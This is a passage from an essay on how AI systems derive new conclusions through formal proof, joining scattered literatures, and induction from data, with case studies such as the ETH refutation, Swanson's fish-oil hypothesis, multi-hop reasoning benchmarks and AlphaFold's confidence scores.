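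The harder problem is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it by legitimate means, and that failure would expose the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, if the conditions of a theorem accidentally contradict each other, the theorem is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the intended problem.

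A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a short statement is right, but longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. It considers the best evidence that the statement is right to be that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That view is reasonable, because a random mistake in a definition would be more likely to make such an intricate theorem false than to leave it provable, but the system's success is a weaker kind of evidence than the proof itself.

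### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a well-known conjecture about the switches puzzle, which computer scientists call 3-SAT. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every method of solving the puzzle with n switches takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

People had found methods much faster than trying every setting. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, gives the record as of August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰. ETH allowed further progress, perhaps to 1.1ⁿ or 1.01ⁿ, but implied that the base could not get arbitrarily close to 1. Most of what a model could have read on the subject would have encouraged it to believe ETH. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity,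 Lifting*, told students that after more than 50 years the best methods barely improved on brute force, and that it seemed reasonable to conjecture that no method could do much better.

ETH is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. On 26 October OpenAI announced a refutation that its own model had found independently. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the time that OpenAI's algorithm needs for n switches and m conditions as

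(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The first factor grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size, so only the second matters here. Its exponent is n times log log n / √log n (up to a constant), and that multiplier shrinks towards 0 as n grows. For any c > 0, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, which contradicts ETH.

Nobody could have discovered this by timing the algorithm. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, and the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. On any puzzle that fits in a computer, the algorithm is no better than brute force, so only a proof can show that it is faster on large enough puzzles.

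The proof needed only the definitions of 3-SAT and of an algorithm, but it was new to everyone, including the people who had proposed the hypothesis 27 years earlier.

ETH's failure also shows that a deduced conclusion is only as secure as its premises. Researchers had used ETH to derive many results about the difficulty of other problems, such as finding k people in a group of n who all know each other. The obvious method takes about nᵏ steps, and if ETH were true, no method could do fundamentally better as k grows. The deduction is still valid, but because ETH is false, it no longer gives any reason to believe the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow points out. A model that had learned such results without the condition that ETH is true would be certain of them for a bad reason.

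The models found the ideas for refuting ETH, but people had reasons beyond the models' output to be certain that it is false. Both companies formalised their results in Lean. Szeider, a computer scientist, confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself when he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead, but Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

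Lean was especially important at the start. According to the page for Anthropic's paper, people understood "some parts" of it, so at that point a program had checked more of the argument than people had grasped. A model can run Lean itself, and the certainty it gains this way is still derived, as with a calculator. The check justifies that certainty, and a model that was equally confident without one would have much weaker grounds.

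### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's earlier release of mathematics, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. Only some of the results had been through a checker. According to the Xena Project, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most thorough consumer service.

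The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches wrong signs, which a reader can easily miss. The model had written up all three as proofs, like the rest, so its claim to have proved a result did not guarantee that it had. OpenAI had warned at release that unformalised results might contain errors, as Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

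Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem is correct either, because the code may prove something else. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper, for instance, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from partway through. The corollary is an impressive result, but the conjecture rests on the part of the paper that Lean hasn't checked. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the other formal statements with the papers or compiled all the code, though the Xena Project saw no reason to expect failures.

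The three withdrawals are less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, since it counts only what people found in a day. Readers of the remaining papers are in much the same position as Hardy was with Ramanujan's unproved results. Many of the model's proofs pass Lean, which is a good reason to expect that most of the others are right, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the papers with complete formal proofs are not a random sample. A wrong proof can't be formalised, so the model's mistakes should all be in the papers without a complete formal proof.

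## New conclusions by joining scattered records

Suppose someone wrote in a letter on 4 March 1650 that the mill had burned down the day before, and a diarist in the next village wrote that a shepherd was born on the day of the mill fire. Anyone who read both would conclude that the shepherd was born on 3 March. If the two documents have been in different archives ever since and nobody has read both, nobody today knows his birthday, even though it can be worked out from the records.

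A model trained on both the letter and the diary could derive the date. The inference is as strict as a step in a proof, but its premises are less certain than definitions, because the letter may be misdated or the diarist may have misremembered. Most of the connections that interest scientists give weaker conclusions, because the inference itself is uncertain too.

### Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge

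Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, named such conclusions in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). Some papers show that A affects B, others show that B affects C, and specialists in one field don't read the other. Together, the papers suggest a connection between A and C that no one has noticed. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes such literatures as logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive", meaning roughly that they don't cite each other.

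Swanson's best-known case concerns Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut. He compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous, with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. No references connected the two groups. Swanson proposed, for the first time in print, that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

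DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, tested the idea on 32 patients, randomly assigning each to 12 fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. Fish oil delayed cold-induced attacks, but only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease. In a letter about an early report of the trial, Swanson wrote that it supported his main point, that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge. The trial does support his point, but only modestly, because it was small and the treatment worked for only one of the two kinds of patient.

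The outcome of his next case was less clear. In 1988 he listed eleven connections in the literature between magnesium and migraine. Two German trials of magnesium followed in 1996. In a trial of 81 patients, Peikert and colleagues found that attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on a placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit in their trial of 69 patients.

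### Why two true links may not make a chain

After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed the drugs because they inferred from these two facts that the drugs would save lives. The drugs increased deaths, even though both premises were true. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

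A can affect C by a second route that outweighs the first, as these drugs did by causing dangerous heart rhythms themselves. A may also change B too little to matter, or change it only in healthy people when C occurs in sick people.

Correlations show how loose the connection can be. If A and B have correlation r₁, and B and C have correlation r₂, the correlation between A and C can be anything in the range

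r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If the correlation between A and B (r₁) and the correlation between B and C (r₂) are both 0.6, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It is sure to be positive only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1, so if r₁ and r₂ are equal, each must exceed about 0.71.

A joined hypothesis is also open to later refutation in a way that a valid deduction is not, because a third paper can break the causal chain even if the first two papers are right. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists the hidden refutation as one form of undiscovered public knowledge, alongside the undrawn conclusion. So a model that finds two papers suggesting a treatment has reason to look for a paper with evidence against it before becoming confident.

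### The reversal curse

No specialist had read both of Swanson's literatures. A large model may well have trained on both, but it hasn't necessarily connected them, because pre-training includes no step that compares one document with another.

Early models could miss the most obvious consequence of a single record. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models (trained them further) on invented facts, each worded 30 ways, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They then gave the models a description and asked for the person's name. The largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time when the description had come before the name in training, but never when the name had come first. In the latter case, models assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

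Something similar seemed to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 trained on. If the prompt contained the fact, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals.

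A model with the reversal curse would have trouble using a method like Swanson's. Someone who starts from Raynaud's has to ask what would make the blood less viscous, but a paper on fish oil is likely to mention the oil first and its effects second. Writing out the steps doesn't solve this, because the model still has to recall the oil from its effect. Searching the papers does, because a search finds the sentence whichever of the two comes first.

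### Two-hop questions

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model needs one fact about whom Russ married and another about where that person was born. Researchers call each fact a hop and the unnamed spouse the bridge between them.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 trios of person, spouse and city, and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on them. For 450 trios, the training data included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn to join facts. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. The models answered two-hop questions about these 243 fairly well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they could state each fact separately.

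The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. But in those cases somebody has already brought the facts together, so this helps little with undiscovered knowledge. A more relevant test paired an invented fact with a real one. For instance, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model might be asked who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy averaged about 20%, and since no document mentioned both the person and the creator, the models must have joined the facts.

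The difficulty comes partly from how the network is built. For each token the model writes, the text passes once through a stack of layers, from bottom to top, so a lower layer has to identify the bridge before a higher layer can look up a fact about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models on symbolic facts and found that the lower layers did identify the bridge. The upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, and could look up a second fact only if it had been the second hop of another question in training. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers passed the text through the same layers twice, which is called a looped architecture.

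Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a related fault in how models use facts they learn late. A model fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan can name her new country, but when asked for the head of state of the country she is a citizen of, it may name her old country's. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 30% of such questions about new facts, compared with 54% when the same kinds of questions relied on facts it knew before. Shi then added a training step that made the model's internal state after "the country she is a citizen of" resemble its state after "Japan", and accuracy rose to 71%.

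Training a model on text that joins facts about some people may not help it join facts about others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered up to 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require joining two facts. Adding text that joined facts about some of the people raised two-hop accuracy for those people to as much as 76%. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at about 1%, which suggests that the models had learned associations about individuals rather than a general method of joining facts.

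### Larger models since 2025

Larger models do better, though scores on real facts can be misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could get this right just because her name and "United States" often appear together. They therefore exclude questions whose starting subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

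In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) reduced the risk by chaining unrelated facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age when he died. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

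For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they let the model do more computation before it replies. Without them, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani estimates that the limit has since risen to four or five hops for GPT-6 Astra, from two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question starts from Belgrade and requires the model to identify the city's airport, the inventor it is named after, the number of letters in his surname, and the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts. When the question started further back, from the river that runs through Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right in 20% of attempts. The test was informal and used 24 prompts. Subramani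 suspects that Astra's looped architecture explains the improvement, which would fit what Zhang and colleagues found in small models.

Models still join facts more reliably when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families without a chain of thought. When the prompt gave the facts, under invented names and among decoys, the models correctly answered every two-hop question. From memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions, even though they had correctly answered a question about each fact. But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. Given a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, the same models could name a point exactly two steps from a given one only 9–40% of the time. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language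 Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and found none that reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, even when a few short sentences in the prompt contained all the facts.

A chain of thought adds recalled facts to the model's input. It also lets a reader check each premise and the link between them separately, which is a good reason to ask for one even when the model can reach the conclusion without it.

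However, all these questions specify which facts to join. Swanson had to find the pair himself, and a million papers make about 500 billion pairs.

### Finding a hidden fact without a question

In one set of experiments, models combined training records without being told which ones to use. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by codes such as "City 50337". A single distance puts a place on a circle around the known city, and circles around three cities usually meet at one point. The training data contained about 5,000 slightly inaccurate measurements for each place, none from a city less than 2,000 km away. When asked afterwards to name each city, with no measurements in the prompt and no chain of thought, the models were right 56% of the time.

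With so many measurements, a perfect reasoner would be almost certain that City 50337 is Paris, so the models' errors came mainly from how they joined the measurements.

Another experiment trained models on flips of biased coins. Each training example showed only a few results, while telling a 70% heads coin from an 80% heads coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating a coin's bias. But those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability, and the researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. The models had combined evidence from many examples without becoming certain of the conclusion.

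These models succeeded where the two-hop models failed, probably because thousands of examples gave evidence about the same label. The mill example has only one letter and one diary, and Swanson's case falls in between, with dozens of articles on each side. The results also date from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, trained on data made for the purpose that contained little irrelevant text.

### Google's co-scientist

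Google has built a system that looks for connections of Swanson's kind. Gottweis and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and in *Nature* in 2026. Several copies of Google's Gemini, each with different instructions, search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in pairs and revise the best. Because they do this in writing, the limits on joining facts inside the weights matter much less.

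José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London tried it on a question whose answer their laboratories had found but not yet published. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which travel between cells in a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to get into a new cell, and cf-PICIs take their tails from viruses that infect bacteria. Each kind of tail works only on certain bacteria, yet almost identical cf-PICIs occur in very different species. The researchers wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread to such different species.

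The researchers gave the system a page of background, the question and references that included their 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take tails from viruses. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs combine with tails from a variety of viruses and so reach a wider range of bacteria, which was essentially what the laboratories had already found.

The hypothesis is a chain in Swanson's sense. Earlier papers had established that cf-PICIs take tails from viruses and that the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Penadés told *New Scientist* in 2025 that everything the system needed had already been published, but in separate pieces. According to the magazine, the researchers had at first assumed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of a virus in the same cell. The system may have reached the answer because it did not share this assumption, which had held the researchers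 back.

If that assumption had been right, the hypothesis would have been false even though both premises were true. The laboratories needed experiments to rule the assumption out. Their work, published in *Cell* in 2025, showed that cells release the shells without tails, that the shells pick up tails outside the cell, and that the complete particles carry their DNA into other species.

Penadés told the BBC that the system's four other hypotheses also made sense, so plausibility alone couldn't identify the right one. The system ranked the right one first, but a single success is little evidence of how often its top-ranked hypothesis is right. The result also wasn't new to humans, since the laboratories already knew it. But if nothing had leaked, the system must have derived it.

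### How certain a joined claim can be

Let p be the chance that both premises are true, and l the chance that the conclusion holds if they are. The conclusion might also hold for some other reason even if a premise is false, and r is the chance of that. Then

P(conclusion) = p·l + (1 − p)·r.

In the mill example, the link is strict, so l = 1. If the letter and the diary are each 95% reliable and their errors are independent, p is about 0.90. Since r is only 1/365, the chance that the shepherd was born on 3 March is also about 90%. If a third document, also 95% reliable, independently gives the same birthday, the chance rises above 99.99%, because two mistaken sources would rarely give the same wrong day. If its author copied the date from someone who had joined the letter and the diary, the third document adds nothing. When the link is strict, a model can therefore be nearly certain of something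 no person knows, provided it has enough independent records.

If the premises of a causal chain are just as reliable, but such chains hold only half the time and r is 5%, the conclusion has about a 46% chance of being true. Certainty about the premises would raise that only to 50%. Another hundred papers on how fish oil changes the blood would hardly help, because the main doubt is whether the chain holds.

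Half is probably too high. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, although most start with a chain of evidence at least as good as Swanson's. Some fail because of side effects or cost, but many don't work. Famous successes such as fish oil are a poor guide to l because people remember the chains that turned out to be right.

A hypothesis is less likely to be true if it comes from a system that produces them in bulk. Suppose a system lists 1,000 causal chains, of which 20 are real, and researchers test them all in trials that detect 80% of the real ones and give a false positive for 5% of the rest. They would get 16 true positives and 49 false ones, so a hypothesis that passed its trial would have only about a 25% chance of being true. Passing a second, independent trial would raise the chance to about 84%, but most of that certainty would come from new measurements.

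## New conclusions from patterns in data

In 2021 nobody had determined the structure of G6Pase-α, an enzyme that carries out the last step when the human body makes glucose. AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicted the structure and gave most of it a very high confidence score. It used what it had learned from the structures of other proteins, without any document that stated the answer or premises that strictly implied it.

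Induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, is the hardest case for the thesis, because the structure of an unexamined protein is an empirical fact that nobody has measured, like the shepherd's birthday. However, proteins with similar sequences usually have similar structures, so data on other proteins reduce the uncertainty about this one. In the terms of the information argument, I(X;D) is well above zero. So although nobody had measured the structure of G6Pase-α, it was not an unrecorded fact as defined earlier. The inference is the same kind as the one about the shepherd's kidneys, with a far more specific conclusion.

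### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, a neural network but not a language model, takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts where each one ends up. It also gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The test itself compares the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction with those in an experimental structure, and 100 is a perfect match. *Fold or flop* explains that part of the network learned during training to predict the result of this test, so AlphaFold can estimate its own error before anyone determines the structure by experiment.

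Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared predicted and actual scores for 10,215 protein chains that AlphaFold had not trained on, with about 2.8 million residues. The line that best fitted the results was

actual score = 0.967 × predicted score + 1.9.

Residues with a predicted score of 90 had an average actual score of about 89, and those with a predicted score of 50 averaged about 50. The predictions were therefore well calibrated, though they were predictions of a score rather than a probability. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.73, so many individual residues scored much higher or lower than predicted.

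Experimental structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins at the time. AlphaFold gave 58% of them a score above 70, which usually means the backbone of the chain is about right, and 36% a score above 90. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold's low scores identify these about as well as programs designed for the purpose.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the predicted residues were from their positions in experimental structures. The distances are in ångströms (Å). For scale, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

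| Confidence score | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Experiments don't agree perfectly either. When researchers crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the positions differed by a median of 0.3 Å. But this variation accounts for only part of the prediction error, and some very confident predictions were wrong. In one protein, six consecutive residues all scored above 90 for confidence but did not match the experimental data at all, while the published structure matched it closely.

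Some of these misses are unavoidable given AlphaFold's inputs. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that its predictions don't account for the small molecules that bind to a protein or for the protein's surroundings. If a protein has one shape on its own and another with a drug attached, the sequence can't determine which shape a crystallographer will find. The score also covers only local accuracy, and a prediction can get each half of a protein right but the angle between them wrong.

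AlphaFold's predictions are still accurate enough to be useful in experiments. Crystallographers can often work out a structure from X-ray data by starting from a good guess. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 recent structures that researchers had solved by harder methods, probably because this shortcut had failed. With AlphaFold's predictions as the guesses, the shortcut worked for 208 of them.

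### Sex from retinal photographs

Biologists had long believed that a protein's sequence largely determines its structure, so people knew there was a pattern for AlphaFold to find. A model can also find a pattern that nobody expected. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2017) trained an image-recognition network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested it on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999. The network could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.97, which means that, given one randomly chosen photograph from each sex, it could tell which was which 97% of the time. It also estimated age to within 3.26 years and predicted smoking, though much less well, with an AUROC of 0.71. Nobody had thought that several of these things could be predicted from such photographs.

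One derived claim, that a retina reveals a person's sex, was new to people and is supported by thousands of test cases. The other, that a particular photograph shows a man's retina, is usually not new, since the patient knows his own sex. It could be new if the photograph were old and the hospital had lost its records. But AUROC measures only ranking, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean that the network classifies 97% of photographs correctly.

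Later networks did less well. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained one on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, its accuracy was 86.5% on photographs from the same source and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Anyone who expected the first figure to hold elsewhere would have been overconfident by about eight percentage points. The network relied heavily on the fovea, the central pit of the retina, so it could plausibly do worse in a clinic where many patients have damage there. A network by Munk and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.80 on retinal fundus photographs.

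### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

Language models can also pick up patterns from scientific text. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in each of 200 summaries, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods the same. The models and a separate group of 171 neuroscientists then tried to pick the real version from each pair. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose text it predicted better.

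The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. When Luo and colleagues counted only the answers from people in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on the item, human accuracy was still only 66.2%.

Several checks suggest that the models were not recalling the papers. The models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early studies were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers published by 2022, and it scored 72%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were apparently using the background and methods to predict a study's outcome.

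Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence, measured by the difference in perplexity, and found that all the models were right more often when they were more confident. They call this calibration, but it is a weaker property than calibration as defined earlier. The models never gave a probability, so one can't check whether they were right 90% of the time when 90% sure.

BrainBench is also easier than forecasting in one respect, because researchers write the background of a summary after they know the result and may emphasise whatever makes that result look natural. The neuroscientists had the same hints, so this doesn't explain why the models beat them, but a model given only a study's plan might score below 81%.

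The models tested date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones may well do better. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so models don't have to read the literature as people do to learn from it. The correlation between which items models and experts found hard was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Agreement among several models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

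### The frontier between known and arbitrary

The proof of the Kalai–Vempala bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for inductive discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead divide statements into three bands. The observed band contains what the training data state. The old assumption still holds in the arbitrary band, where almost everything is false. The frontier lies between these two and is a relatively small set of conjectures that the data make plausible but don't settle. Given the training data, the probability that a frontier statement is true is at least α and at most β, both strictly between 0 and 1.

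Suppose a model devotes a share F of its output to frontier statements. Let γ be the average probability that these statements are true, counting each one in proportion to how often the model makes it. The expected share of discoveries in its output is then γF, and the expected share of frontier hallucinations is (1 − γ)F. Dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate:

discoveries per hallucination = γ/(1 − γ).

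If γ is 0.5, the model makes one discovery per hallucination. At 0.9 it makes nine discoveries per hallucination, and at 0.1 it makes nine hallucinations per discovery. Because γ is an average of numbers between α and β, the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). A model can raise this ratio by choosing more probable conjectures, but the most probable ones set the upper limit.

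We can read AlphaFold's results this way if we count a predicted position as true when it is within 2 Å of the experimental one. Residues with a score above 90 give nine discoveries per error, and those between 70 and 80 give about two. Residues below 70 give more than three errors per discovery.

The formula is simple, and most of the philosophical content is in the definition of the frontier. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a statement obvious if the data already determine its truth, and they group such statements with the observed ones. Since every provable theorem has probability 1 in standard probability theory, even a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would count as obvious. So the conclusion that a model that makes discoveries must also hallucinate doesn't apply to deduction. It also assumes that the model states its conjectures as facts. A model that called conjectures 50%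 likely would not mislead anyone if half of them turned out to be false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then ask how much of a model's output can consist of discoveries. In the notation used earlier for the Kalai–Vempala bound, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected share is at most

β(MF + Mis + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

and, again with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

α(1 − ρ)(MF − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)).

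Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall in the arbitrary band instead of on the frontier. The proofs also require measuring calibration without grouping any frontier statement with an observed one.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, with α = 0.3, β = 0.8 and ρ = 0.2, and false statements are so common that the term with s is negligible. Between about 2% and 8% of its output should be discoveries if the monofact rate is 10%, and between about 12% and 40% if the rate is 50%. The monofact rate matters because discoveries, like hallucinations, come from the missing mass. If miscalibration is as large as the monofact rate, the lower bound drops to zero.

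### Experiments on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the materials task, a model had to give the exact chemical formula of a crystal from a list of elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms, but not which element was at each position. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025. Both models' original training data ended in mid-2024, so the models could not have been trained on the answers.

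In the genomics task, a model received a sequence of 200 DNA bases and had to find the single edit that would change the sequence's activity in three cell types by given amounts. The data came out in October 2024, again too late for the models to have seen them, and the researchers held back some examples for testing.

In both tasks and for both models, discoveries increased with the monofact rate. For gpt-oss-20b on materials, the share of test formulas it found in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. Letting the model reason for longer raised the success rate at every monofact rate but did not remove the trend. The variety of the training data doesn't seem to explain the trend either, because discoveries still rose with the monofact rate when sets of 10,000 examples all covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements.

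Hallucinations also rose when the test materials came from the same 2024 copy of the database as the training examples, as the theory predicts. For the 2025 materials, 98–99% of the answers were formulas absent from the training data regardless of the monofact rate, so this share could hardly grow. Instead, a higher monofact rate meant that more of the answers were discoveries and fewer were hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data, because the newer materials contain quite a different mix of elements. The theory covers only new statements from the same source as the training data, so it didn't predict this improvement.

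Repeated training removed the benefit of a higher monofact rate. When gpt-oss-20b went through the second stage of training three or five times instead of once, its calibration error increased as the monofact rate rose, and discoveries stayed roughly flat. The extra passes helped at low monofact rates and hurt at high ones. This fits the lower bound, where miscalibration cancels the effect of monofacts.

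The experiments support the direction of the effect better than they support the bounds. A monofact is a statement that occurs once in the theorems, but a combination of elements that occurs once in the materials task. A training set with only water (H₂O) and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂) would have a monofact rate of 0 by combinations and 1 by formulas. This may partly explain why the model still found over 21% of the formulas when the monofact rate was supposedly zero.

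The task is also quite different from real discovery. The model was given atomic positions from the material it had to name. Without them, its success rate at the highest monofact rate fell from 27.8% to 20.6%, though the gain from monofacts stayed about the same. However, the scoring may have been too strict, since another formula could also have met the requirements. When only one of 16 attempts is right, someone still has to identify the correct one.

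### Systematic facts or abductive guesses

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that many discoveries are neither arbitrary nor systematic facts, the two classes Kalai and Vempala distinguish, because they begin with abduction, which means proposing a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence. One of their examples is August Kekulé, who said that a daydream of a snake biting its own tail had given him the idea that benzene molecules are rings. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore reject a simpler account suggested by Kalai and Vempala's distinction, in which discoveries are systematic facts that nobody has worked out yet, so how often individual facts appear in the training data shouldn't matter.

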